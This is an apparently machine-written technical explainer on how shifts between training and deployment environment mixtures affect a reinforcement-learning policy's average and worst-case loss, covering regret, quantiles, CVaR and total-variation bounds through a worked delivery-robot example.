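# Distribution shift between training and deployment, and its effect on a policy's worst-case performance

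## Policies, environment parameters and the two distributions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a machine-learning system is trained and those in which it is used. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, the shift is often a change in the mixture of environments. A walking robot may practise on many simulated floors, most of them dry, and then work in a building where more of the floors are wet. The individual floors are the same as in training, and only the proportion of wet ones has changed. If the robot copes badly with wet floors, it will do badly more often, and its measured worst-case performance can be much worse than in training. How much worse depends on both what the robot learned from the training mixture and how often it encounters conditions it handles badly in deployment, two factors that are easy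 to confuse.

### Policies, episodes and loss

A policy is a rule that chooses actions from what it observes. In current work it is usually a neural network. Each action changes the state of the environment and brings a reward, a number the designer has assigned to what just happened. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping condition, and its return is the sum of its rewards. In a task with no natural end, that sum may not exist. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual remedies: a cap on the number of steps, or a discount factor below 1 that shrinks each reward for every step of delay.

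Returns can differ greatly between tasks. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained policies for a simulated hopping robot to move forward as fast as possible. At every step the reward is the robot's forward speed, plus a bonus of 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, and a return above 2,500 roughly means that it hopped to the end without falling. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used a mouse in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The mouse gets a single reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese, and the episode ends then or after 128 steps.

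A loss puts such tasks on one scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. It is the gap between the highest possible return and the policy's return, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns. For the mouse, this is 1 minus the return. With the experimenters' discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that takes the shortest path to cheese 20 steps away has a return of about 0.98 and a loss of about 0.02, while a mouse that never reaches the cheese has a loss of 1. If chance affects an episode, the loss is the average over many episodes in the same environment. The highest and lowest possible returns must be the same for every environment in a family. If each maze's own best return were the upper limit, a maze with no route to the cheese would have no meaningful loss.

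### One simulator, many environments

An environment parameter is a quantity that stays fixed throughout an episode and determines which environment the policy faces. One example is the torso mass in the hopper's simulator. Changing it produces a different robot, which needs different forces to stay upright. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass (between 3 and 9, with a mean of 6), ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The policy had to do well without knowing any of these values.

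In the mouse's maze, the parameter is the layout, which consists of the walls, the starting square and the position of the cheese. The rules for moving and the reward are the same in every layout, as in the maze example of *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). A parameter can be one number or a long list. For a language model, it could be the type of request a user sends.

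The literature has several names for the same idea. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls a simulator with open settings an underspecified environment, and the settings its free parameters. Others write of levels, as in a video game, or of contexts. The definitions also differ slightly. Dennis and colleagues let the free parameters change at every time step, whereas Kirk and colleagues require the context to stay the same throughout an episode. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) has the same requirement for a context that the policy cannot observe. The stricter definition is more convenient here because every episode then belongs to exactly one environment, and one probability per environment is enough to describe a mixture.

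### The distributions P and Q

The training distribution P gives the probability of each parameter in training, and the deployment distribution Q gives its probability in use. Write $\theta$ for a parameter and $L(\pi,\theta)$ for the loss of policy $\pi$ in the environment that $\theta$ determines. The average loss under P is

$$L(\pi,P)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,L(\pi,\theta),$$

and the average under Q is the same sum with $Q(\theta)$ as the weights. (For a continuous parameter such as mass, an integral replaces the sum.) Domain randomization, the standard training method for such families, draws parameters from a fixed P and adjusts the policy to make this average small. As Dennis and colleagues point out, a good average guarantees nothing about a particular difficult setting, which is one reason to look also at the tail average, the mean loss over only the worst fraction a of environments.

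The support of a distribution is the set of parameters to which it gives positive probability. According to Kirk and colleagues, the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, is to train a policy on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range. The training distribution P is uniform over those 200 levels, so nearly all the test levels lie outside its support.

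A shift to environments that never occurred in training is a different problem from a shift to environments that occurred only rarely. Where the supports coincide, the density ratio $Q(\theta)/P(\theta)$ is how many times more probable a parameter is in deployment than in training. The ratio has no finite value for a parameter that never occurred in training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, assume a shared support throughout their analysis and warn that without it a policy can do badly in the environments that training left out.

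### Which environments are hard

For example, a delivery robot's environment might have a single parameter, the state of the floor, which stays either dry or icy throughout a delivery. The figures are illustrative.

| Floor | Loss of the trained policy | Probability in training (P) | Probability in deployment (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.02 | 99% | 90% |
| Icy | 0.60 | 1% | 10% |

Ice is the hard parameter. The hard share of a distribution is the total probability it gives to hard parameters, written p for training and q for deployment, so here p = 0.01 and q = 0.10. Both distributions have the same support, and ice has a density ratio of 10. With a larger set of parameters, we have to choose a loss or regret threshold above which an environment counts as hard, and the hard share depends on that choice. The robot's two losses are so far apart that any sensible threshold gives the same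 hard share.

The hard share also depends on the policy. Rajeswaran and colleagues used a standard method to train three hopper policies, one each at torso masses 3, 6 and 9, and tested each across the range. Even masses slightly different from the training mass made the policies unstable, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. Mass 9 is therefore hard for the policy trained at mass 3 and easy for the one trained at mass 9.

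Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their trained policies on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, and coloured each position on a map by the return. The positions where policies failed varied with the training method and with how often the cheese had been away from the top-left corner in training. Some otherwise good policies failed at isolated positions.

Comparisons of two policies by hard share must therefore use the same set of hard parameters for both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by classifying mazes independently of any one trained policy. For each maze in their main class of interest, some policy that is perfect at a substitute goal (go to the corner) falls short at the intended goal (go to the cheese) by more than a set amount.

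Some environments are bad for every policy. The maze generator puts a wall on each available square with probability 25% and does not check that a path to the cheese exists. If the walls close the cheese off, every policy has a return of 0 and a loss of 1. Regret takes this into account by subtracting the lowest loss that any policy could achieve in the same environment:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=L(\pi,\theta)-\min_{\pi'}L(\pi',\theta).$$

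*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) defines regret the same way in terms of returns, as the shortfall from the best policy for that level. Since the lowest achievable loss is never negative, regret can never exceed loss, so an environment with high regret always has high loss. An environment can have high loss without high regret, as in the closed-off maze, where the regret is 1 − 1 = 0.

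This matters when a program chooses the training environments. Dennis and colleagues compared a maze generator rewarded for lowering the policy's return with one rewarded for the gap between two learning agents' returns, an estimate of regret. The first can get a perfect score by walling in the goal, which teaches the policy nothing. The second gets zero for an impossible maze, so it scores higher with mazes that one agent can solve and the other cannot yet. Impossible mazes still count in a forecast of deployment, because more of them means worse results whatever the policy. Loss includes those results, but regret counts only the part of the loss that a better policy could avoid.

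A policy that cannot observe the parameter may be unable to avoid some regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two environments with no optimal policy in common. A policy that cannot tell them apart must have some regret in at least one, however much it is trained. This would be true of a dry floor and ice that looks like one, if the best policy is to drive at full speed on the dry floor and creep on the ice. For the delivery robot, suppose that a more careful policy would do much better than 0.60 on ice, so that ice is hard by either standard.

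### Changes of other kinds

Researchers in this field use "shift" loosely. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five places where a shift can start: the initial state, how states produce observations, how a policy runs on its hardware, how actions change the state, and the reward.

A move from P to Q is narrower than most of these. Only the probabilities of the parameters differ, and each parameter still produces the same environment, with the same observations and rewards. It would be a different kind of change if the delivery company began to penalise late parcels more heavily, which changes the reward, or if the robot's camera got scratched, which changes the observations. A change in observations alone can sharply reduce a policy's return. In benchmark results that Wibowo and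 colleagues collect, modest random noise on the observations cut the return of a simulated running robot from 5,751 to 901.

A policy's own behaviour can also change which states it visits. Work on learning from recorded data often uses "distribution shift" for the mismatch between the recorded states and those the learned policy reaches. Wibowo and colleagues treat the change in visited states as a consequence of learning, not a source of shift, because the environment has not changed. For example, a robot that discovers a short cut past the loading bay will spend more time near it, but the floors and probabilities stay the same.

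Where the boundary falls depends partly on how the problem is written down. Kirk and colleagues write the parameter into the initial state, so a change in how often slippery floors occur changes the starting conditions but not the laws of motion. Wibowo and colleagues likewise count a layout set at the start of an episode as initial state, but they class replacing one robot arm with another partly as a change in how actions affect the state. If training used one camera angle and deployment uses another, it is natural to say that the observations changed, but if the angle varies from episode to episode with known probabilities, it is a parameter like any other. The rule that turns a parameter into an environment has to stay the same between training and deployment.

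### Two routes from probability to performance

Let $\pi_P$ be the policy that comes out of training on P. Its average loss in deployment is

$$L(\pi_P,Q)=\sum_{\theta}Q(\theta)\,L(\pi_P,\theta).$$

P appears in this formula only through the policy, and Q only through the weights. These are the two routes by which probability matters.

Training probability shapes the policy. The robot's loss of 0.60 on ice depends on its training run, in which one delivery in a hundred was icy, so mistakes on ice added little to the average loss that training was reducing. A different P could have led to a different policy and a different loss on ice. Training on more ice would not necessarily have improved the policy. Jiang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that trains on far more ice than it will ever meet. Because ice is hard to spot in advance, the car may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather.

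Deployment probabilities determine how often the policy faces conditions it handles poorly. After training, its loss on ice stays at 0.60 under any Q. But in deployment the robot meets ice on about 100 of every 1,000 deliveries, while its owner would have expected 10 from the training probabilities.

Both routes appear in a short proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Suppose a policy is perfect on easy mazes and fails completely on hard ones. Its average loss in training exceeds the best achievable average by at most p, so training that accepts any policy within a small margin of the best may produce this one whenever p is below that margin. In deployment the same failures are weighted by q, so the average loss is high if q is large.

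Experiments can isolate either route. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept each hopper policy fixed and measured its performance at many torso masses, so the average loss under any Q on those masses can be calculated from their measurements. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead trained separate policies, with the share of mazes from their hard generator ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They tested all the policies on mazes from one fixed distribution, so any systematic difference in the results had to come from training. Comparing a robot's record before and after it moves to a new building isolates neither route if the robot's maker also retrained the policy in between.

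## Which measures of worst-case performance depend on probability

If nobody retrains the delivery robot, its loss stays at 0.02 on dry floors and 0.60 on ice, but its average loss rises as icy floors become more common. Whether its worst-case performance also gets worse depends on which of several quantities researchers mean by "worst-case". The strict worst case depends only on which environments are possible. A quantile, a tail average or a highest average over nearby distributions also depends on how probable each environment is, and some of these measures can change a great deal when the mixture shifts by a few percentage points.

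### The strict worst case

The strict worst case is the highest loss over the support of the distribution:

$$\max_{\theta:\,P(\theta)>0}L(\pi,\theta).$$

For the robot, this maximum is 0.60. The formula depends on the probabilities only through the condition $P(\theta)>0$. Changing the distribution doesn't change a fixed policy's loss at each parameter, so the maximum is the same for every distribution with the same support. For example, the robot's maximum is 0.60 whether there is ice on one delivery in a million or on 99 in 100.

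The strict worst case can change only when parameters enter or leave the support. In a heated building where ice never forms, the worst case falls to 0.02. In a building where a corridor can flood and the robot's loss during a flood is 0.90, the worst case rises to 0.90, even if the flood comes once in ten years.

The strict worst case does not depend on probability, which helps an owner who does not know Q. The average loss cannot exceed the highest loss, so an upper bound on the strict worst case also bounds the average loss under every distribution with the same support.

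The highest loss in a sample depends on probability, even though the strict worst case does not. If a tester draws 100 deliveries from P, the chance that at least one is icy is about 63%, so more than a third of such tests would miss the ice and find a highest loss of 0.02. With 100 deliveries from Q, the tester is almost certain to see ice.

The regret version replaces loss with regret:

$$\max_{\theta:\,P(\theta)>0}\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

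A minimax-regret policy minimizes the highest regret. If the lowest achievable losses are 0.02 on dry floors and 0.10 on ice, the robot's highest regret is 0.50. Adding an address that no policy can reach would raise the strict worst case to 1 but leave the highest regret at 0.50. Reweighting environments within the support does not change the highest regret either, because the lowest achievable loss in an environment does not depend on how often that environment occurs.

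However, regret is hard to compute because it requires the best policy for each environment. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the approximations commonly used in training track the policy's success rate rather than its regret. An approximation can also bring back the problem of impossible environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* warns that overestimating the value of a state can give an unsolvable level a high score.

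### Quantiles and tail averages

A quantile of loss is the lowest threshold that the loss stays within, except in a fraction a of cases:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_a(\pi,P)=\min\{t:\Pr_{\theta\sim P}[L(\pi,\theta)\le t]\ge 1-a\}.$$

VaR stands for value-at-risk, the name used in finance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) applies it to the losses of a portfolio. With a = 0.05, VaR is the 95th percentile of the loss. For the robot under P, this is 0.02, because 99% of deliveries have that loss. It would still be 0.02 if the loss on ice were 1, because a quantile does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are.

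The tail average, or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), does include those cases. The worst 5% of the robot's deliveries consist of all the icy ones, which make up 1% of the total, and enough dry ones to supply the other 4%. Their mean loss is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.60+0.04\times 0.02}{0.05}=0.136.$$

This calculation is easy to get wrong. A common definition of the tail average is the mean of all losses at or above the quantile. The robot's quantile is 0.02, so this definition includes every delivery and gives the overall average of 0.0258. Counting only losses strictly above the quantile leaves just the ice and gives 0.60. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several such definitions. Most agree when losses vary continuously, but they can differ when the loss distribution has jumps, as the robot's does. Some are then no longer coherent, meaning they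 break one of a set of basic axioms for risk measures (for example, that the risk of a sum is no more than the sum of the risks). *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the theory for the discrete case, which matters in practice because any test on a finite sample of environments produces a discrete distribution.

A definition that works in both cases writes the tail average as a minimum over thresholds t:

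$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\pi,P)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[(L(\pi,\theta)-t)_+\big]\right\}.$$

The expression $(L-t)_+$ is the excess of the loss over the threshold t, or zero if there is none. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the probability of a loss above t, divided by a. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction a of environments have losses above it, so the minimum is at the quantile. For the robot with a = 0.05, a threshold of 0 gives 0.516, a threshold of 0.02 gives 0.136, and a threshold of 0.10 gives 0.20. The lowest value, 0.136, matches the tail average from the direct calculation.

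The fraction a sets how much of the distribution the tail average includes. At a = 1, the best threshold is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary mean. As a shrinks, the average includes fewer dry deliveries. At a = 0.01 or below, it includes only icy ones, so it equals the strict worst case of 0.60. For a continuous parameter such as friction, the limit as a approaches 0 is the essential supremum, the highest loss after discarding any set of parameters with total probability zero.

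### The highest average over nearby distributions

Quantiles and tail averages take P as given. If the owner's estimate of 1% ice is wrong, both may be wrong as well. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey a field that starts from this problem. Its practitioners consider a whole set of distributions $\mathcal{U}$ and judge a decision by its highest expected loss over the set:

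$$\max_{P'\in\,\mathcal{U}}L(\pi,P').$$

The result depends on the chosen set of distributions. Early work used all distributions with a given mean and variance, but very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so these sets always include implausible distributions. Later work uses all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution.

For the robot, the set could contain every distribution on the support of P whose total variation distance from P is at most 0.05, so that no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points. The worst distribution in this set has 6% ice and gives an average loss of 0.055. Reducing the maximum distance to zero gives the average loss under P, while raising it to 1 allows all the probability to go to ice, which gives the strict worst case again. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a theorem that coherent risk measures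 are the highest averages over particular sets of distributions. The tail average is one such measure, and its set consists of reweightings of P.

### How the measures respond to more ice

The table keeps the robot's policy fixed and changes only the share of icy floors.

| Share of ice | Average loss | Strict worst case | 95th percentile | Worst-5% average | Highest average within distance 0.05 |
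|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.026 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.136 | 0.055 |
| 4% | 0.043 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.484 | 0.072 |
| 6% | 0.055 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 0.078 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.107 |

The 95th percentile of loss stays at 0.02 when ice becomes four times as common, then jumps to 0.60 as the hard share passes 5%. An owner who monitored only this figure would have no warning. The jump is so large because the robot has no losses between 0.02 and 0.60. With many kinds of floor and a smooth range of losses, the percentile would rise gradually.

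A rise in ice shows up earlier in the tail average, which increases by 0.116 for each extra percentage point of ice, compared with 0.0058 for the ordinary average. Once ice fills the whole worst 5%, the tail average stops increasing. A rise from 6% to 10% ice leaves it unchanged but still raises the highest average within the given distance. A measure that depends on probability can therefore be insensitive to some changes in it, and the fraction a determines which ones.

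### What papers call the worst case

Many papers on robust reinforcement learning use "worst-case performance" to mean performance in the strict worst case. In *RRLS*, a suite of benchmark tasks, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) define the field as learning policies with the best worst-case performance over a range of adversarial environments. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) likewise optimizes performance under the worst parameter in a set fixed in advance, and tests the method on 19 simulated control tasks.

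Other papers use "worst case" to mean a quantile. Rajeswaran and colleagues train for the tail average but report the 10th percentile of returns, which is the 90th percentile of loss, as a proxy for the worst case. By this standard, the delivery robot's worst-case loss would be 0.02 even if 9% of its floors were icy.

A paper's theory and experiments sometimes use different measures. In *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) prove results about the single worst environment, but in their experiments they sample 100 environments at a time and report performance in the worst 10% of them. One task is a hopping robot with varying density and friction. If a return of 3,000 counts as a loss of 0 and a return of 0 as a loss of 1, domain randomization and their method both have an average loss of 0.25. In the worst tenth, domain randomization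 has a loss of 0.58 and their method 0.32, a difference that doesn't appear in the averages. This is good evidence about the tail but weaker evidence about the worst environment in the whole parameter range, which the sample may not contain.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed the tail average as a standard test. They sample 10,000 random solvable levels and run the policy ten times on each. They then rerun the policy on the levels with the lowest success rates to get the score. In a robot-navigation task, all the training methods they compared had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but their own method did better over a wide range of smaller tails. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adopted the same test. On a set of mazes where regret can be computed, its regret-based training method did far better on the worst solvable levels than the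 alternatives.

The second run corrects a bias that can be large. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares policies for four-legged robots on their worst 25% of levels. In its example, a policy has a 50% chance of success on each of 2,000 levels, so the tail average of the loss should be 0.50. With four attempts per level, though, about a quarter of the levels will show one success and a sixteenth will show none. If the tester picks the worst quarter and scores it on the same attempts, the loss comes out at 0.81. The paper's remedy is to rank the levels on one set of episodes and score them on another.

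*Absolute Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "worst-case" to mean bad luck within a single environment. The method trains a policy to raise a lower bound on its return, equal to the mean return minus k times the variance. If the variance is at least 1 and k = 3, at least 90% of episodes beat the bound. None of the measures above would detect failures due to bad luck, because $L(\pi,\theta)$ already averages over the random outcomes within an environment. For example, a robot that drops one parcel in ten at random on every floor has the same loss on each floor, so its strict worst case equals its average.

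### Which measure suits which purpose

The strict worst case is the right measure when a single failure is intolerable. If ice could send the robot down a stairwell onto someone, an owner would want to know about the 0.60 however rare ice is. It is also the right measure when an attacker is looking for the robot's weak points, because the attacker can make a rare condition common.

The strict worst case is too demanding for most other purposes. Kuhn and colleagues write that treating all the parameters in a set equally, however improbable, can make decisions overly conservative. You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that users often have preferences about performance across environments that the single worst one does not reflect. If the robot's simulator can produce a flood with a probability of one in a billion and a loss of 1, the strict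 worst-case loss stays at 1 even when the loss on ice falls from 0.60 to 0.10. The regret version has a similar weakness. According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, a policy can reach the lowest attainable bound on regret while it could still improve in other environments, and training based only on the highest regret then stagnates.

A tail average gives the one-in-a-billion flood almost no weight, but impossible environments can dominate it. If one maze in twenty has no route to the goal, every policy has a worst-5% loss of 1. Rutherford and colleagues therefore remove the unsolvable levels first. On the remaining levels, the failure rate is close to regret, so their test is roughly a tail average of regret. Extreme but possible conditions can cause the same problem. On three of the five robots that Gilewicz and colleagues tested, no training method solved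 more than 5% of full-difficulty terrains. Every method's worst-25% loss there must be at least 0.95, which makes the methods hard to distinguish by this measure.

The highest average over nearby distributions makes most sense when the probabilities themselves are in doubt, but using it requires deciding how wrong P might be. If the robot's owner chooses a distance of 0.05, the measure includes distributions with up to 6% ice, which leaves out Q, with 10%.

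### Probabilistic robustness

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise between average and strict worst-case performance. It studies image classifiers, not policies, and small changes to an image's pixels take the place of environment parameters. Ordinary training optimizes only average performance. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change to each image and trains the classifier on that. Probabilistic robustness requires the classifier to be right for all but a small fraction ρ of the possible changes, which amounts to controlling a quantile of the loss. Because quantiles are hard to optimize, the paper's algorithm minimizes the tail average, which is never lower than the quantile and therefore gives an upper bound on it.

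"Probabilistically Robust Learning" (Robey et al., 2022) argues that a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy lost to strict robustness. It proves a result for one simple problem, separating two bell-shaped clouds of points with a linear rule. If the rule is allowed to fail on a fraction ρ of perturbations, the loss in ordinary accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any ρ above zero. The loss does not disappear when ρ is zero.

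The results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, show how much the choice of measure can affect a comparison. The loss is the share of images that count as failures.

| Training method | Unchanged images | More than 1% of random changes cause an error | An attack causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial (PGD, a standard method) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
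| Probabilistically robust | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The probabilistically robust classifier performs best of the three under random changes, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary classifier on unchanged images. It does no better than the ordinary classifier under attack, where the adversarially trained classifier does far better than both. For most images, some of the possible changes are damaging, but less than 1% of them, so random noise seldom hits one even though an attacker nearly always finds one.

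The possible changes are the same under random noise and under attack, and only their probabilities differ. When Robey and colleagues drew the changes uniformly at random, the probabilistically robust classifier had an average loss of 0.06, but its loss was 0.99 when an attacker chose them.

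## How far a shift can move the performance of a fixed policy

Suppose the delivery robot's owner moves it, with its policy unchanged, to the building where ice is ten times as common. Only the probabilities differ, so we can bound the change in performance by comparing the two distributions, without knowing how the policy works or how training produced it.

### Two kinds of environment

Let the policy have a loss of $\ell_E$ in every easy environment and $\ell_H$ in every hard one. Its average loss in training is $\ell_E+p(\ell_H-\ell_E)$, and in deployment q takes the place of p. Subtracting one from the other gives

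$$L(\pi,Q)-L(\pi,P)=(q-p)(\ell_H-\ell_E).$$

When the hard share of the robot's deliveries rises from 1% to 10%, the average loss roughly triples, from 0.0258 to 0.078. The rise is 0.0522, which is the 0.09 increase in the hard share times the 0.58 difference between the two losses, so it doesn't depend on the starting share. If ice went from 41% to 50% of deliveries, the average would also rise by 0.0522, but from 0.258 to 0.310, which an owner might hardly notice.

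The tail average responds more strongly, up to the point where ice fills the whole worst fraction a:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\pi,Q)=\ell_E+\min\!\left(\frac{q}{a},\,1\right)(\ell_H-\ell_E).$$

Until q reaches a, extra ice raises the tail average 1/a times as fast as it raises the mean, or 20 times as fast when a = 0.05. Over the whole move, the robot's worst-5% average rises from 0.136 to 0.60. That increase of 0.464 is about nine times the increase in the mean.

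Real environments rarely fall into two groups with one loss each, and the mixture inside a group can shift too. Suppose half of the ice in training was thin frost, with a loss of 0.30, and half was black ice, with a loss of 0.90, so the average loss on ice is still 0.60. If all the ice in the new building is black, the average loss there is 0.108 instead of 0.078. Even if the share of ice stayed at 1%, a change to all black ice would raise the average loss from 0.0258 to 0.0288. The share of hard cases doesn't capture changes like these, so the general bounds compare the whole distributions.

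### The total variation bounds

The total variation (TV) distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. The change is largest for the set of all parameters that are more probable under Q. Both distributions sum to 1, so these parameters gain as much probability as the others lose, and that amount is the TV distance.

The bound on the mean follows directly. The change in average loss is

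$$L(\pi,Q)-L(\pi,P)=\sum_\theta\big(Q(\theta)-P(\theta)\big)L(\pi,\theta).$$

The parameters that gain probability add at most TV times the highest loss, $\ell_{\max}$. Those that lose probability take away at least TV times the lowest loss, $\ell_{\min}$. The same argument with P and Q exchanged covers a fall in the average, so

$$|L(\pi,Q)-L(\pi,P)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\,(\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}).$$

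For the robot, the TV distance is 0.09 and the bound is 0.09 × 0.58 = 0.0522, which equals the actual change. When the loss takes only two values, the bound is exact whenever each parameter's probability moves in the same direction as its group's. An owner who does not know the robot's highest and lowest losses can use 1 for their difference, because losses lie between 0 and 1, and this gives a bound of 0.09.

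The range of the losses therefore measures how fragile a policy is. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) use the term "worst-case sensitivity" for the rate at which the worst possible mean loss rises with the size of a small shift. For total variation, they show that this rate is half the range. The factor of one half appears because they measure the shift by summing the absolute differences between the two distributions, which gives twice the TV distance used here.

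The bound on the tail average takes one more step. Recall that the tail average is a minimum over thresholds t, so any particular threshold gives an upper bound on it. Choose the quantile of the loss under P as the threshold for both distributions. The excess loss $(L-t)_+$ lies between 0 and $\ell_{\max}-t$, so its mean rises by at most TV times $\ell_{\max}-t$ when Q replaces P. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\pi,Q)\le t+\frac1a\,\mathbb{E}_Q[(L-t)_+]\le \mathrm{CVaR}_a(\pi,P)+\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\,(\ell_{\max}-t)}{a}.$$

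The quantile is never below the lowest loss, so the rise is at most TV times the full range, divided by a. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit for a fall. In *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets*, Li, Chaliasos and Xu (2026) prove a lemma of this form for a system that sells claims on rare events against a shared reserve. They use it to show that a small error in the probabilities only slightly changes the number of claims the reserve can back.

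The quantile version of the bound is useful when the losses vary smoothly. If a policy's 95th percentile of loss is 0.50 and its highest loss is 0.60, a small shift can raise its worst-5% average by at most 2 × TV, while the full-range version gives a limit of 12 × TV. Gotoh and colleagues find that the exact rate for small shifts depends in the same way on the distance between the highest loss and the quantile. No general bound based on TV alone can have a smaller rate.

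The robot's training quantile equals its lowest loss, so the two versions agree. The table gives the upper limit on the robot's worst-5% average as the ice spreads, starting from 0.136 at 1% ice.

| Share of ice in deployment | TV distance | Actual worst-5% average | Limit from TV × range ÷ a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.005 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| 3% | 0.020 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 5% | 0.040 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
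| 6% | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.600 | 1.180 |

At 1.5% ice the bound is exact: 0.005 × 0.58 ÷ 0.05 = 0.058, and 0.136 + 0.058 = 0.194. At 10% ice it allows a tail average of 1.18, which is higher than any possible loss. The bound does not cap the tail average at the highest loss, and it becomes uninformative once the TV distance is comparable with a.

A sharper result avoids this. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, prove that if the TV distance is at most r and r is less than a, then

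$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\pi,Q)\le \frac{r}{a}\,\ell_{\max}+\left(1-\frac{r}{a}\right)\mathrm{CVaR}_{a-r}(\pi,P).$$

If r is at least a, the limit is $\ell_{\max}$. Their condition is weaker than a small TV distance, since it only requires the cumulative probabilities of the losses to differ by at most r. The formula describes a tail in which new cases with the highest possible loss take up r of the available fraction a, and the worst of the old cases fill the remaining a − r. At 1.5% ice, a tenth of the tail has a loss of 0.60 and the worst 4.5% of training deliveries, with an average loss of 0.149, fill the rest, so the total is again 0.194. At 10% ice, r exceeds a and the limit is 0.60, which is also exact.

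### The worst distribution at a given distance

For the highest average loss over all distributions within TV distance r of P, Kuhn and colleagues give an exact formula:

$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le r}L(\pi,Q)=r\,\ell_{\max}+(1-r)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}(\pi,P).$$

The mean loss rises most when probability r moves from the environments with the lowest losses to an environment with the highest loss. In the resulting mean, the first term comes from the probability that moved, and the second comes from the probability that stayed, which is the worst 1 − r of the training distribution.

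No other distribution Q within distance r of P gives a higher expected loss. Any such Q shares at least 1 − r of its probability with P. A shared portion of size 1 − r can contribute at most as much as the worst 1 − r of P, and the remaining r can contribute at most r times the highest loss. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar proof. Control engineers use the same formula, for example in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022).

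With r = 0.09, the robot's worst distribution is the training distribution with nine percentage points of probability moved from dry floors to ice. The moved probability contributes 0.09 × 0.60 = 0.054. The worst 91% of training deliveries consists of the 1% on ice and 90% on dry floors, which contribute 0.006 + 0.018 = 0.024. The sum is 0.078, so the actual deployment distribution Q is the worst one at its distance.

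The simpler range bound also gives 0.078, because dry floors all have the lowest loss and are common enough to supply all the probability that the shift moves. The range bound and the exact formula differ when few environments have the lowest loss. If a policy's losses were spread evenly from 0 to 1, its mean loss would be 0.50, and for r = 0.5 the range bound would allow a mean of 1. The exact formula gives 0.875, because the half of the probability that the shift doesn't move still includes environments with losses only slightly above 0.5.

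The formula uses the highest loss over every environment that Q may include, so the result depends a good deal on whether Q may include environments that never occurred in training. If the new building has a corridor that can flood, with a loss of 0.90, the worst mean at distance 0.09 becomes 0.081 + 0.024 = 0.105. Kuhn and colleagues also describe the version in which Q must stay within the support of P, which brings the robot's worst mean back to 0.078. If the losses have a continuous distribution, a Q restricted in this way can get arbitrarily close to the limit but cannot reach it, because the environments with exactly the highest loss have probability zero under P.

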